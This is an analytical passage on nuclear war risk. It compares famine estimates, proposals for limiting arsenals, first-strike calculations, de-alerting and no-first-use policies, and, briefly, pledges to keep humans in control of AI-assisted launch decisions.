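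Xia's results make it possible to check this for each country. The table gives the change in available food in the second year after a war, when trade has stopped and people eat half the grain now fed to animals.

| Soot | United States | Russia | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | +71% | +25% | −2% | −1% |
| 16 Tg | −1% | −56% | −41% | 0% |
| 27 Tg | −33% | −81% | −60% | +3% |
| 47 Tg | −79% | −89% | −82% | −18% |
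| 150 Tg | −99% | −99% | −100% | −65% |

*Estimates from Xia and colleagues, compared with food supplies in 2010 and rounded. They leave out the destruction in the countries at war.*

Russia would face a severe famine after 16 Tg of soot, even if it won the war. The United States could get through the same year with about as much food as before, because it grows so much animal feed and would no longer export any. The threshold for disaster there lies somewhere between 16 and 47 Tg. India would lose little food even after 37 Tg, so most of the people who starved after a war with Pakistan would live outside India. Self-assured destruction, the idea that an attack would also ruin the attacker, is therefore a serious argument when applied to the northern powers but a weak one when applied to India.

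The argument has two other limits. An attacker hoping to escape retaliation would most want to strike silos first, and a strike on silos in open country would burn few cities and might produce little soot. The danger also restrains only leaders who believe in it, and Robock and Toon themselves say military planners treat the environmental effects as collateral damage.

### A limit of 100 warheads

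If a large attack would ruin the attacker, there should be a limit to how many warheads a state could safely use. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, argued for cutting arsenals below the level that could cause a climatic disaster. Pearce and Denkenberger (2018), in *A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapon Quantities*, estimated the limit for a single country at 100 warheads.

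They first asked whether 100 warheads would deter China, which they took to be the most populous country. They estimated that an attack on its largest cities would kill at least 34 million people, about 2.5 per cent of the population, and judged that this would deter any rational leader. They then considered what would happen to the attacker if the war ended trade and shut down industry, leaving farmers without fuel or artificial fertiliser. In six of the nine nuclear-armed states, a substantial share of the population would starve.

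The United States has enough farmland to avoid this, so they studied it separately as the country best able to withstand the effects of its own attack. They assumed that every American warhead hit its target, nobody fired back, and the government rationed food as efficiently as possible. They also assumed that the amount of soot grows with the square root of the number of warheads, which agrees well with the figures from Toon's group.

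| American warheads used | Soot compared with 7,000 warheads | Americans who starve |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 100% | 5 million |
| 1,000 | About 40% | 140,000 |
| 100 | 12% (about 4 Tg) | None |

*Average results from Pearce and Denkenberger's simulations.*

These assumptions favour the attacker, so using more than 100 warheads would probably harm the attacker more than the results suggest. But the results do not show that the limit should be exactly 100. The study tested no number between 100 and 1,000, and a government that believed its survival was at stake might accept 140,000 deaths. The study also counts other harm, such as more than $12 trillion in extra American spending on food over a decade, but that figure is for an attack with only 100 warheads. The limit is a judgement about how much damage a country should accept, and for the United States the calculation would support a limit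 of 300 warheads about as well.

Pearce and Denkenberger respond to the objection that leaders can be irrational by arguing that no number of weapons can protect against a nuclear state willing to accept its own destruction. They accept that attacks on an enemy's weapons would produce less smoke, but think that the threat of such attacks deters less than a threat to cities. If a first strike might destroy part of the force, they propose putting all 100 warheads on submarines or aircraft.

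The last answer overlooks that some submarines are always in port for repairs. If only a third were at sea, a country would need 300 warheads to keep 100 of them safe. The paper acknowledges that the effects of first strikes and missile defences need more study.

A limit for each country also doesn't settle how much damage a war between two or more of them would do. Nine states with 100 warheads each would have 900, and in Xia's estimates 500 explosions of 100 kt are enough to leave 2.5 billion people without food. According to Pearce and Denkenberger, Robock and Toon have argued for a worldwide limit of 100 warheads, and Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, for 50. Baum chose a low number because nobody knows how much cooling civilisation could survive, and concluded that 50 would be too few for deterrence.

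Other proposals would allow more warheads. Robock and Toon propose in the Federation of American Scientists' *Saving Money and Saving the World* that the United States and Russia immediately cut their arsenals to between 100 and 200 warheads each. Tegmark (2015) suggests in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* that no country have more than 200, because the threat to destroy 200 cities already deters about as much as any threat can.

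Neither proposal would remove the danger its supporters describe. Tegmark accepts that 200 warheads are at or above the threshold for a catastrophic cold spell. The method used by Toon's group gives 23 Tg of soot for 144 warheads of 100 kt on Chinese cities, enough to leave about a billion people without food in Xia's estimates. In *Nuclear Famine*, a report for an international campaign of doctors against nuclear weapons, Bivens (2022) concludes that no nuclear arsenal is small. That conclusion follows if the high soot estimates are right. If they are far too high, several hundred warheads might cause no global famine, and the case for a limit would depend on the deaths the weapons caused directly.

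### An estimate of what limits could achieve

A charity-research group in the effective altruism movement has estimated the value of campaigning for arsenal limits, assuming that the United States, Russia and China would each keep no more than 350 warheads.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Yearly chance of nuclear war | 0.6% |
| Deaths in an average war | 3.2 billion, 97% of them from famine |
| Warheads each side fires without the limit | 1,000–1,100 |
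| Reduction in harm from all nuclear wars if the limit holds | 48% |
| Chance that a campaign succeeds | 1.5% |
| Cost of the campaign | $17.6 million |

The 48 per cent comes from assuming that harm is proportional to the number of warheads. A fall from about 1,050 to 350 on each side then removes two thirds of the harm from wars involving the three countries. The limit doesn't affect a war between India and Pakistan, so the overall reduction is 48 per cent. If the toll instead grows with the cube root of the number of explosions, as it roughly does between Xia's two larger wars, the limit removes only about 31 per cent of the harm from the wars it affects and 22 per cent overall. An average war would still kill over 600 million fewer people, if the group's other figures are right.

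The chance of success is much less certain. The group combined an estimate of 17 per cent, based on the record of past arms control treaties, with one of about 0.000002 per cent, which it got by multiplying the low chances of persuading each of three governments separately. Its answer of 1.5 per cent depends heavily on how it weighted the two. A commenter pointed out that the geometric mean, which suits numbers so far apart, would be 0.006 per cent. But multiplying the three chances probably makes agreement look too unlikely, since each government would be more willing to accept a limit if the others did.

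The group spent only a week on the estimate and later set the idea aside, partly because it doubted that a campaign could succeed. It also assumed that weaker deterrence would do very little harm, with additional conventional wars offsetting less than 0.001 per cent of the benefit. Its figure for the benefit of a limit therefore holds only if smaller arsenals do not make nuclear war itself much more likely.

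## Whether small arsenals make war more or less likely

Deep cuts could roughly halve the famine after a large war, so they would lower expected harm unless they more than doubled the chance of war. Nobody can directly measure how cuts affect that chance, so analysts ask how many of a country's weapons would survive a surprise attack. Leaders have a reason to strike first if they expect to lose their own weapons or think they can destroy their opponent's. First-strike stability means that neither side would gain by striking first, even in a crisis. It is possible with small arsenals, but they leave less room for error in estimating what the other side has.

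### Calculating a first strike

The simplest calculation is for missiles in silos:

expected survivors = N × (1 − k)^w

Here N is the number of silos, k is the chance that one warhead destroys one silo, and w is the number of warheads the attacker sends at each. If k is 0.8 and w is 2, each silo has a 4 per cent chance of surviving. On average, 16 of 400 silos would survive, but only 1.6 of 40.

The chance of a perfect strike changes far more. With these figures, an attacker would have about a 1 in 12 million chance of destroying all 400 silos, and a 1 in 5 chance of destroying all 40. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic view that even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect, because an attacker cannot be sure of destroying all of it. In this example, at least one of the 40 missiles has an 80 per cent chance of surviving.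 That would probably deter a leader who would be safe without attacking, but perhaps not one who expected to be attacked within the hour.

The value of k depends heavily on accuracy:

k = reliability × (1 − 0.5^((r/c)²))

Here r is the distance within which an explosion destroys the silo, and c is the typical miss, the distance within which half the warheads land. If 15 per cent of missiles fail and the typical miss equals r, then k is about 0.43. Halving the typical miss raises k to 0.8. If two warheads are sent at each of 400 silos, the number of surviving silos then falls from 132 to 16. More accurate enemy missiles can thus reduce the number of a country's silos that survive by as much as scrapping seven eighths of them before the attack.

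These formulas treat each warhead's success as independent of the others, but a fault common to all the attacker's missiles could ruin the whole strike. They also assume that the victim waits for the attack to arrive before retaliating. A government could launch its missiles sooner, but then a false alarm could start a war.

### Why the type of force can matter more than its size

Suppose two countries have identical missiles in silos, and one attacks the other with the same 80 per cent chance of success per warhead.

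| Each side's force | Total warheads | Sent at each silo | Attacker has left | Victim has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 missiles with 3 warheads each | 1,200 | 2 | 400 | 48 |
| 133 missiles with 3 warheads each | 399 | 2 | 133 | 16 |
| 400 missiles with 1 warhead each | 400 | 1 | 0 | 80 |

*Invented forces; average results.*

Both smaller forces have about 400 warheads, but the one with three warheads on each missile would create a much stronger temptation to strike first in a crisis. After a first strike with that force, the attacker would have eight times as many warheads left as the victim. With one warhead on each missile, the attacker would use up its whole force and still face 80 warheads. A treaty that removed two of the three warheads from every missile would therefore take away most of the temptation to strike first, which would remain if the treaty removed two thirds of the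 missiles instead.

Submarines at sea and missiles on the move are harder to destroy than missiles in silos because the attacker has to find them first. Suppose a country has 100 warheads spread evenly across five submarines, two of which are at sea. An attack destroys the three in port, and the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding each of the other two. On average, 36 warheads survive, more than twice as many as from 400 silos hit by two warheads each. Now suppose the country has 100 single-warhead missiles on trucks instead, and half are away from their bases. If the attack destroys all those at base and one in five of the rest, 40 survive.

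Leaving submarines out of an assessment can make a nuclear force look much more vulnerable than it is. Reppy and Kelleher (2017), in *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers*, recall that Americans in the 1980s worried intensely about a Soviet strike on their ICBMs but hardly mentioned their submarines, which could have retaliated even if the ICBMs had been destroyed.

But a small submarine force puts many warheads in few places. If an opponent learned to track submarines, a country with two at sea could lose both in an hour, whereas no single discovery would expose 400 silos to a new danger.

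### Why cheating matters more at low numbers

Hidden warheads matter more when arsenals are small, because 50 of them add 5 per cent to a force of 1,000 but 50 per cent to a force of 100. Suppose a treaty allows two countries 1,000 single-warhead missiles each, all in silos, and one country secretly builds 50 more. If it attacks with everything, an average of 192 of its victim's missiles survive, compared with 200 if it had not cheated. If the treaty allows only 100 missiles each, 12 survive instead of 20. Cheating destroys eight more missiles in both cases, which reduces the surviving force by 4 per cent under the higher limit and 40 per cent under the lower one.

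Even if neither government had cheated, one that suspected its rival of hiding 50 warheads might build 50 of its own. The rival's inspectors might then find them.

The American political scientist Charles Glaser argues that a country with a very large arsenal can tolerate having some vulnerable weapons, since the others can do nearly as much damage without them. In a small arsenal, each vulnerable weapon is a larger part of the threat, so an attacker gains more by destroying it. Small forces therefore need to be harder to destroy than large ones, and agreements to limit them need stricter inspection.

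Glaser still favours exploring small arsenals, with between several dozen and about 200 warheads for the United States. A few hidden weapons would matter less to a country with 100 well-protected warheads than to one with none. The argument therefore supports careful cuts, and is a stronger objection to cutting to zero than to cutting to 200.

### How many are enough

Robert McNamara, US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, set the best-known standard, assured destruction. It required American forces to be able to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry, even after a Soviet first strike. Pentagon analysts calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would be more than enough, and that doubling the number would destroy hardly any more industry.

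The standard was partly a way to control spending. Testimony published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a US think tank that opposes deep cuts, cites officials of the time who said the standard was mainly meant as a fairly easy test of how much was enough. The standard is therefore weak evidence of what Soviet leaders feared. McNamara later said that both superpowers had built far more than they needed to retaliate, and in the 1990s he considered 500 warheads enough.

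In *Remembrance of Things Past*, first published in 2010, Forsyth, Saltzman and Schaub (2016) proposed an American arsenal of 311 warheads: 100 on ICBMs, 192 on submarines and 19 on bombers. All three worked for the US Air Force or its colleges. They started from the idea that a country needs to threaten only as much damage as an attacker could gain by conquering it. During the Cold War, French planners put that level of damage at about 50 million people, roughly the population of France, or 100 to 150 Soviet cities.

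*Minimum Deterrence and its Critics* (Forsyth, Saltzman and Schaub, 2010) argued that the force could lose half its weapons and still strike back more than 150 times. That ability depends almost entirely on the submarines. If an attacker sent two accurate warheads at each silo, only about four of the 100 ICBMs would survive, and the bombers might be caught on the ground. If half the submarine missiles were at sea, about 100 warheads would survive in all, which is fewer than 150 but still enough to destroy every large city in Russia.

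Other proposals allow larger arsenals. In 2012 a commission of Global Zero, a disarmament campaign, suggested 900 American warheads, half of them deployed, and no ICBMs. In 2013 the Obama administration found that the United States could safely cut its deployed strategic warheads by up to a third from the New START limit, to a little over 1,000.

| Standard | Warheads | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
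| Forsyth and colleagues | 311 | The whole US force |
| McNamara, 1960s | About 400 of 1 Mt | Warheads that reach their targets |
| McNamara, 1990s | 500 | Each superpower's force |
| Global Zero commission, 2012 | 900 | The whole US force, half of it deployed |
| US government, 2013 | A little over 1,000 | Deployed strategic warheads only |

The largest number is based on a different purpose for the weapons. The Obama administration rejected minimum deterrence, a posture that keeps only the weapons needed for a credible retaliatory strike, and wanted to keep threatening military targets. Its finding therefore shows that even a government with a long list of targets thought it had more warheads than it needed. In 2010 the head of US Strategic Command had told the Senate that 1,550 was the lowest number he could endorse, so official judgements of the minimum can fall by hundreds of warheads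 within three years.

The American public would accept even fewer warheads. Reppy and Kelleher cite a 2004 poll, taken when the United States had more than 8,000 warheads, in which the median American guessed that it had 200 and thought that was more than enough.

### The case against minimum deterrence

Keith Payne, a former US defence official who heads the National Institute for Public Policy, is among the firmest critics of these proposals. In *Why US Nuclear Force Numbers Matter*, Payne (2016) argues that nobody knows how many weapons deterrence requires, and that the number could change with the leader or the crisis. He would keep a large and varied force because he thinks having too few weapons could lead to nuclear war, while having too many wastes money.

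Payne also doubts that threatening cities always deters. American planners in the Cold War thought that Soviet leaders valued their own control and their armed forces above their cities, and threatening these took many more warheads than threatening cities. If deterrence failed, a president with a small force might have no option but to destroy enemy cities and lose American ones in return. McNamara said in 1962 that using such a force against a major nuclear power's cities would be "tantamount to suicide". Payne considers a threat to kill civilians on that scale both immoral and hard to believe, especially when the United States makes it on behalf of an ally.

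BASIC's *Minimum Deterrence*, a reply to an earlier study that Payne directed, objects that these doubts apply to deterrence at any number. If leaders are too unpredictable for 300 warheads to deter them, it is hard to see why 1,500 would. BASIC adds that a list of everything every possible enemy values could run to thousands of targets, so this standard can justify almost any arsenal.

BASIC makes the stronger argument about unpredictable leaders. A ruler who would accept the loss of 100 cities is unlikely to be deterred by a thousand more warheads. Payne's point about options is harder to dismiss, but it is mainly about how a country can use its weapons rather than how many it has. A president with 300 warheads could still fire one at a military base. The moral objection is weaker than it looks, because thousands of warheads aimed at bases, ports and refineries would burn many cities too.

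The strongest point in Payne's study is that if the United States relied on a few submarines, rivals would have good reason to spend heavily on finding them. BASIC accepts this, and notes that mass-produced underwater drones could make the oceans easier to search. This risk is a reason to keep more than one kind of survivable weapon, which a country could do with a few hundred warheads.

### Better aim and better tracking

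The American political scientists Lieber and Press (2016) argue in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* that technology has made all nuclear forces easier to destroy. In 2006 they modelled a US first strike on Russia with the methods that Cold War analysts had used to show that such a strike would fail. Their results suggested that it could destroy the entire Russian arsenal, because missiles had become much more accurate, sensors had improved, and arms cuts had left fewer targets.

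Accurate conventional weapons add to the danger, but Lieber and Press don't think they could destroy an arsenal on their own. The most powerful American conventional bomb has the force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, compared with about 300 tons for the lowest setting on a US nuclear weapon. A conventional weapon has to hit a silo directly, and bad weather or jamming can make it miss, while a nuclear weapon can miss by some distance and still destroy a silo or a truck that has moved.

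Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, conclude that the United States should improve its ability to destroy enemy weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues debated this argument with them in the same journal, in *New Era or New Error?* (2019). Pelopidas has separately criticised strategists for treating luck as a risk they can calculate. His criticism is a good reason to be wary of a model that predicts a perfect strike. Nobody has ever fired hundreds of nuclear missiles at once, and a single missed submarine could destroy dozens of cities. Lieber and Press accept that many countries could make their forces much harder to destroy, given time and motivation.

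Still, Russian and Chinese planners may fear such a strike even if it would fail. Lieber and Press observe that the United States works openly on ways to destroy other countries' nuclear forces, and that those countries naturally distrust its calls for further cuts.

Evidence that aim and tracking have improved does not clearly support the advice to avoid American cuts. A smaller US arsenal would have fewer weapons able to survive an attack, but also fewer to send at each Russian or Chinese silo. If each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, going from two warheads per silo to one raises the expected number of surviving silos from 4 in 100 to 20. American cuts could therefore make Russia and China feel safer and less inclined to build more weapons or to fire early. The United States would still have more than enough accurate warheads to attack an arsenal as small as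 North Korea's.

### Missile defence and a third large power

Missile defences matter most after a first strike, when few missiles are left to stop. A defence able to shoot down 20 warheads would hardly affect a retaliation with 400, but it could stop every warhead in a retaliation with 16. George Lewis, whose work Reppy and Kelleher summarise, thinks improving defences will make cuts destabilising once the largest powers go below about 500 warheads, unless governments limit the defences too. The threshold is uncertain because interceptors often miss and attackers can use decoys, but planners tend to assume the other side's defence will work. Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the whole United States that President Trump announced in 2025, gives Russia and China another reason to refuse cuts.

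The growth of China's arsenal creates a separate problem. According to Kristensen and Korda, China had more ICBM launchers than either Russia or the United States in January 2026, but far fewer warheads. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) cites a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035.

Two rivals can agree to equal forces, but three cannot each have as many warheads as the other two combined. If A needs at least B + C warheads and B needs at least A + C, adding the two conditions shows that C must have none. A government that insists on matching both rivals therefore makes a three-way agreement impossible.

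The problem is much smaller for a government that wants only to retaliate. If China builds 100 silos, American planners who want to aim two warheads at each silo need 200 more warheads. Planners who threaten only Chinese cities need no more, unless the new missiles put more American weapons at risk. The case for a bigger US arsenal in response to China therefore depends on whether the United States should try to destroy Chinese missiles in a war.

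Forsyth and colleagues wrote in 2010 that China was satisfied with its small arsenal, which they took as evidence that a few weapons are enough. They also warned that missile defences could end that satisfaction. China's expansion since then counts against the first claim and is consistent with the warning, although its leaders may have had motives other than missile defences, such as status.

### How cuts could change the chance of war

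With fewer weapons, crews have fewer chances to drop, lose or mishandle one. If every warhead carried the same small risk, halving the number would halve the chance of an accident. But a warhead in a bunker is much safer than one on a bomber, so scrapping stored warheads would reduce the chance by less than that.

Cutting warheads does not automatically change the risk that a false alarm leads to war. Barrett's fault tree for war by mistake has no term for the number of warheads. Removing vulnerable silo missiles could make leaders less likely to fire on a false warning, because they would have less to lose by waiting. Cutting submarines and keeping the silos could have the opposite effect. Payne (2013), in *Minimum Deterrence*, is therefore right to reject the claim that fewer weapons always mean less risk, but the same reasoning does not support the view that larger arsenals are safer.

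Small arsenals might also make leaders bolder. The Latecomer's *Decreasing the Risk of Nuclear War Is Hard, but Possible* imagines a switch that makes every nuclear weapon a hundred times weaker. A nuclear war would do less harm, but leaders might be more willing to risk one. The article calls this risk compensation and compares it to the first American football helmets, which may have increased deaths because players began to hit with their heads.

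Cuts that leave hundreds of usable warheads probably have little effect on the chance of war. In the earlier example of deterrence, the attacker's expected loss was nine times its gain. Halving the damage from retaliation lowers that to 4.5 times, so attacking still makes no sense. But if the chance that enough weapons survive the attack falls from 90 to 10 per cent, the expected loss equals the gain. Cuts are therefore much more dangerous when they make a force vulnerable than when they just reduce the damage it can do.

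Conventional war is a more serious concern. Reppy and Kelleher point out that as nuclear arsenals shrink, advanced conventional weapons matter more, and weaker countries may keep nuclear weapons to offset them. Pakistan relies on its arsenal to deter India's larger army, and Russia says it needs tactical weapons against NATO. If cuts led stronger countries to think they could safely win a conventional war, the losing side might still use its remaining warheads. Lieber and Press note that for about three decades, NATO planned to use nuclear weapons if it could not stop a Soviet invasion.

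American cuts could also lead Japan or South Korea to lose confidence in American protection and build their own weapons. If both did, the number of nuclear-armed states would rise from nine to eleven and the number of pairs that could fight a nuclear war from 36 to 55, though most of those pairs have no quarrel. Allies' confidence depends on much more than the number of warheads, including American troops and the president's reliability, so a modest cut alone seems unlikely to be decisive.

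The historical evidence is weak. According to Payne, the United States has cut its deployed warheads by more than 85 per cent since the Cold War, and no nuclear war has followed. But better relations with Moscow made those cuts possible and may also have kept the peace. It is still reasonable to think that reducing arsenals to several hundred well-protected warheads on each side would not double the chance of war. There is much less reason for confidence about a few dozen warheads in silos when the other side has accurate missiles and missile defences.

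### Cutting alone, in pairs or together

A country that cuts its arsenal alone leaves its rival with the same number of warheads to use against fewer targets. Forsyth and colleagues argue that the United States could cut to 311 warheads even if Russia did not follow. Russia could then send ten warheads at each American silo and have hundreds left, but it could not destroy submarines it had not found. The claim is plausible as long as the submarines stay hidden. According to The Latecomer, the risk of a global war would probably rise if the United States destroyed all its weapons overnight. The Latecomer also doubts that doubling the US arsenal in response to China would deter enough to outweigh the added danger.

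A unilateral cut also saves fewer lives, because it does not reduce the number of warheads that could hit the country making the cut. Its main advantage is speed, since no other government has to agree.

Cuts by both Russia and the United States reduce attacking warheads as well as targets, so neither side has to become more vulnerable. In 2017, Reppy and Kelleher could say that 500 deployed warheads each would leave the two countries clearly ahead of everyone else. That is no longer true, because China has about 620 warheads and is building more. A new Russian-American treaty could probably still bring some reductions, but going as low as 500 each would now require at least a ceiling on China's arsenal.

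An agreement among all nine states would be harder still. Pakistan builds weapons with India in mind, India also worries about China, China worries about the United States, and the United States has to think about Russia. Reppy and Kelleher also expect disputes over status, such as whether India would accept the same limit as Pakistan. Equal limits could also leave the countries with the weakest conventional forces feeling less safe.

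At an event described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Less Is Better* (2012), the British defence analyst Malcolm Chalmers suggested that governments would accept deep cuts more readily if they could rebuild their arsenals when new threats appeared. But in a crisis, each side would then have to watch the other's factories as well as its missiles.

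## Lowering the risk without cutting the numbers

A government can make nuclear war less likely without scrapping any warheads. Most measures lower the yearly chance of war (p in the expected-harm sum) by making false alarms less dangerous or a deliberate strike less tempting. Plans to limit a war are meant to lower the chance that a small nuclear war grows into a large one. Some of these measures cost little and need no treaty, but nobody can measure their effects directly, and a few might make war more likely.

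### Taking missiles off high alert

De-alerting a missile means adding a step that delays its launch by hours or days, such as storing the warhead separately. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, attacks one of the more ambitious plans. That plan would prevent anyone from launching a ballistic missile within 72 hours, restrict submarine patrols and eventually eliminate land-based missiles.

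Supporters of taking missiles off alert begin with past false alarms. A study from Hoover Press argues that more time to decide would make the risk of a mistaken launch negligible and make it harder for terrorists or rogue officers to fire a missile. The first claim is convincing as long as the missiles stay off alert, because a leader who believes a false alarm can't launch a nuclear attack with missiles that have no warheads.

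Critics worry about a crisis in which both sides start putting the warheads back on their missiles. If one country needs a day and the other needs three, the faster one has two days when it could destroy the other's missiles before they can fire. Each side therefore has a reason to start early, and the other might take this as preparation for an attack. The Obama administration rejected lower alert rates for this reason in 2010. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear De-Alerting Panel at the United Nations*, Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had served with the Russian General Staff, concluded instead that both countries could lower their alert levels significantly without making a crisis more dangerous.

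Supporters have two replies. The Hoover study points out that today's forces would also rush to higher alert in a crisis, so keeping missiles ready doesn't prevent a race. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, argues that the United States would have no reason to put its ICBMs back on alert, because its submarines are enough to deter an attack. That is a good answer for the United States but a weaker one for Russia, which relies more on land-based missiles.

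Ford (2010), in *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time*, observes that supporters and critics of de-alerting both want leaders to have more time. Supporters want to add minutes after a warning. Critics want the extra time to come in the days before a warning, because a leader whose missiles are off alert has to decide earlier in a crisis whether to take a provocative step.

Estimates by Barrett and colleagues allow a rough comparison of these dangers. Their median yearly chance of a war by mistake was 0.9 per cent if leaders might believe a false alarm at any time, and 0.3 per cent if they would believe one only in a crisis. If both countries take their missiles off alert but always restore them in a crisis, de-alerting removes about 0.6 percentage points of risk a year in the first case. With a crisis in 2 per cent of years, the race to re-alert would have to add 30 percentage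 points to the chance of war in each crisis to cancel that benefit. In the second case, de-alerting removes no risk, so any danger from the race would increase the overall risk.

Barrett's figures are probably too high. If the benefit of de-alerting were a tenth as large, an added risk of 3 percentage points per crisis would cancel it. The case for de-alerting is therefore much stronger for missiles that would stay off alert in a crisis, and a country can safely leave them off alert only if it has other weapons that would survive an attack.

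Inspection is another difficulty. Inspectors could check that a silo missile has no warhead, but they could not check a submarine at sea without learning where it was. Governments could start with the easier cases. Kristensen's study for the UN's disarmament research institute, *Reducing alert rates of nuclear weapons*, proposes lowering alert levels in phases.

### Ending launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. US policy is not to rely on it, but the president can still order it. Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, wrote that with flight times of 12 to 30 minutes the procedure amounts to "going to war by checklist" (quoted in Lewis 2007, *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert*). Lewis finds the phrase "hair trigger" unhelpful but shares Blair's worry about how people would perform under such pressure.

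Giving up the option to launch on warning would lower the chance that a false warning ends in a launch, including during a crisis, when de-alerting may fail. A president could order this without changing any missiles, so there would be nothing to re-alert. But a real attack would then destroy most of the silo missiles. The United States could accept that loss because of its submarines. Russia would find it harder, and the Pentagon thinks China is moving towards launch on warning for some of its missiles. Rivals also could not see that the plan had changed, and a frightened president could reverse it.

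Leaders may also want to fire early because an attack could destroy the command posts and communications they would need to order retaliation. Ford would keep the option of launching on warning but make it less tempting by building a command system that could survive an attack. This is one of the better ideas in the debate because it reduces the danger of error without weakening deterrence. Ford also suggests missile defences as a buffer against accidental launches and against false alarms that seem to show a small attack. These are riskier, since Russia and China already fear American defences.

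### No-first-use pledges and checks on leaders

A state with a no-first-use policy promises to use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack. China made this promise in 1964. India has a similar policy but reserves the right to answer chemical or biological attacks with nuclear weapons. A credible pledge would lower the chance of deliberate use and give the other side less reason to strike first out of fear.

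The main objection to a no-first-use pledge is that some states rely on the threat of first use to deter a stronger conventional army, as Pakistan does with India. American allies might also feel less protected. And a pledge is easy to abandon. The Soviet Union made one in 1982, and Russia dropped it in 1993. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (2023), a guide for donors, notes that scholars still disagree about whether such policies are desirable.

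A pledge not to use nuclear weapons first is more believable when a country's forces match it. For decades, China kept nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, which made a surprise attack difficult. As it mounts more warheads on missiles, other governments have less reason to trust its pledge.

In the United States the president can order a nuclear attack without any other official's approval. Some members of Congress want to require a declaration of war before any first use of nuclear weapons. Another proposal would require the defence secretary and the attorney general to confirm the order. If a second person would stop half of all reckless orders, the chance of war from such orders would fall by half, though officials who owe their jobs to the president might rarely refuse.

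Critics say that such checks could slow a response and make American threats less believable. This concern is serious for retaliation, when leaders may have only minutes, but less so for first use, when they would usually have more time. There is almost no evidence about how well a second opinion works. The best-known example is Arkhipov's refusal on the submarine B-59 in 1962, and historians dispute that story.

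### Hotlines, launch notices and system reviews

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. A hotline can help leaders correct a mistake before acting on it, but only if they use the line. When India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022, Pakistan complained that India had not warned it immediately, although their armies have a hotline. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

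Launch notices prevent some false alarms. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Norway had given notice of the research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995, but the notice never reached the radar operators. Such agreements therefore do little good unless someone regularly tests whether the messages get through.

Reviews of warning and command systems look for faults like this one. Blair wrote that serious deficiencies in the safeguards against unauthorised launch came to light routinely, which suggests that more remained to be found. Scott Sagan argued that military organisations may hide their own mistakes, so outside reviewers are useful. The main objection to reviews is that a list of weaknesses would help an enemy who obtained it. Reviews and launch notices have the fewest drawbacks of the measures here,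 because neither makes retaliation less likely.

### Human control of launch decisions

Artificial intelligence could make warning systems better or worse. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Similar software could detect a faulty sensor. But Agahi doubts that a system able to recognise a launch would understand the political situation well enough to judge whether the launch was an attack.

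Predicting an attack before any launch is harder still, because a system has no past nuclear surprise attacks to learn from. In the 1980s the Soviet Union tried to estimate the danger of an attack from signs such as the amount of blood in Western blood banks. Founders Pledge warns that a badly designed modern version could also give false warnings.

The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in charge of their nuclear weapons, and Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use such weapons. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep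 humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that on 4 December the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control.

These promises mostly concern the final decision, and no treaty defines what human control requires. A president who had six minutes to act on a computer's assessment, with no independent way to check it, would still formally be in control. Rules for warning systems would therefore matter at least as much as these promises, but other countries would find it very hard to inspect the software.

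### What to do after the first explosion

Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom* argues that donors should support neglected work that would still help if prevention failed and a nuclear weapon were used (the "boom" of the title). It gives two reasons: most of the expected harm comes from the largest wars, and nobody knows which preventive measures work. The work includes research on how to stop a limited nuclear war from growing, ways to negotiate an end to it, and preparations to protect and feed survivors. An 80,000 Hours interview with Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge raises the problem that leaders may need to negotiate after the war has destroyed their usual means of communication.

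Founders Pledge searched a database of grants and found that at most a thirtieth of private funding for nuclear issues went to such work. Research on escalation received even less, because much of that money went to studies of nuclear winter and emergency food. Of the grants that clearly qualified, only one, for $400,000, was explicitly for research on controlling escalation.

Stopping a war early would save far more people than stopping it late. In Xia's estimates, halting a 4,400-warhead war after 500 explosions would still leave 2.5 billion people without food, while halting it after ten would probably prevent most of the famine. Above a few hundred explosions, harm grows more slowly than the number of explosions. Founders Pledge's claim that harm grows faster than the size of a war is plausible for the step from one explosion to 100.

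Founders Pledge disputes the objection that the work is futile because any nuclear war would become all-out, since nobody knows that it would. The Carnegie Endowment's workshops support this reply, as most answers there implied that a war was more likely to stop after the first use than to escalate. But stopping requires both sides to understand each other, and Founders Pledge cites research that found Chinese experts doubt that anyone could control escalation. An American president might fire one weapon as a limited warning and receive a much larger reply than expected.

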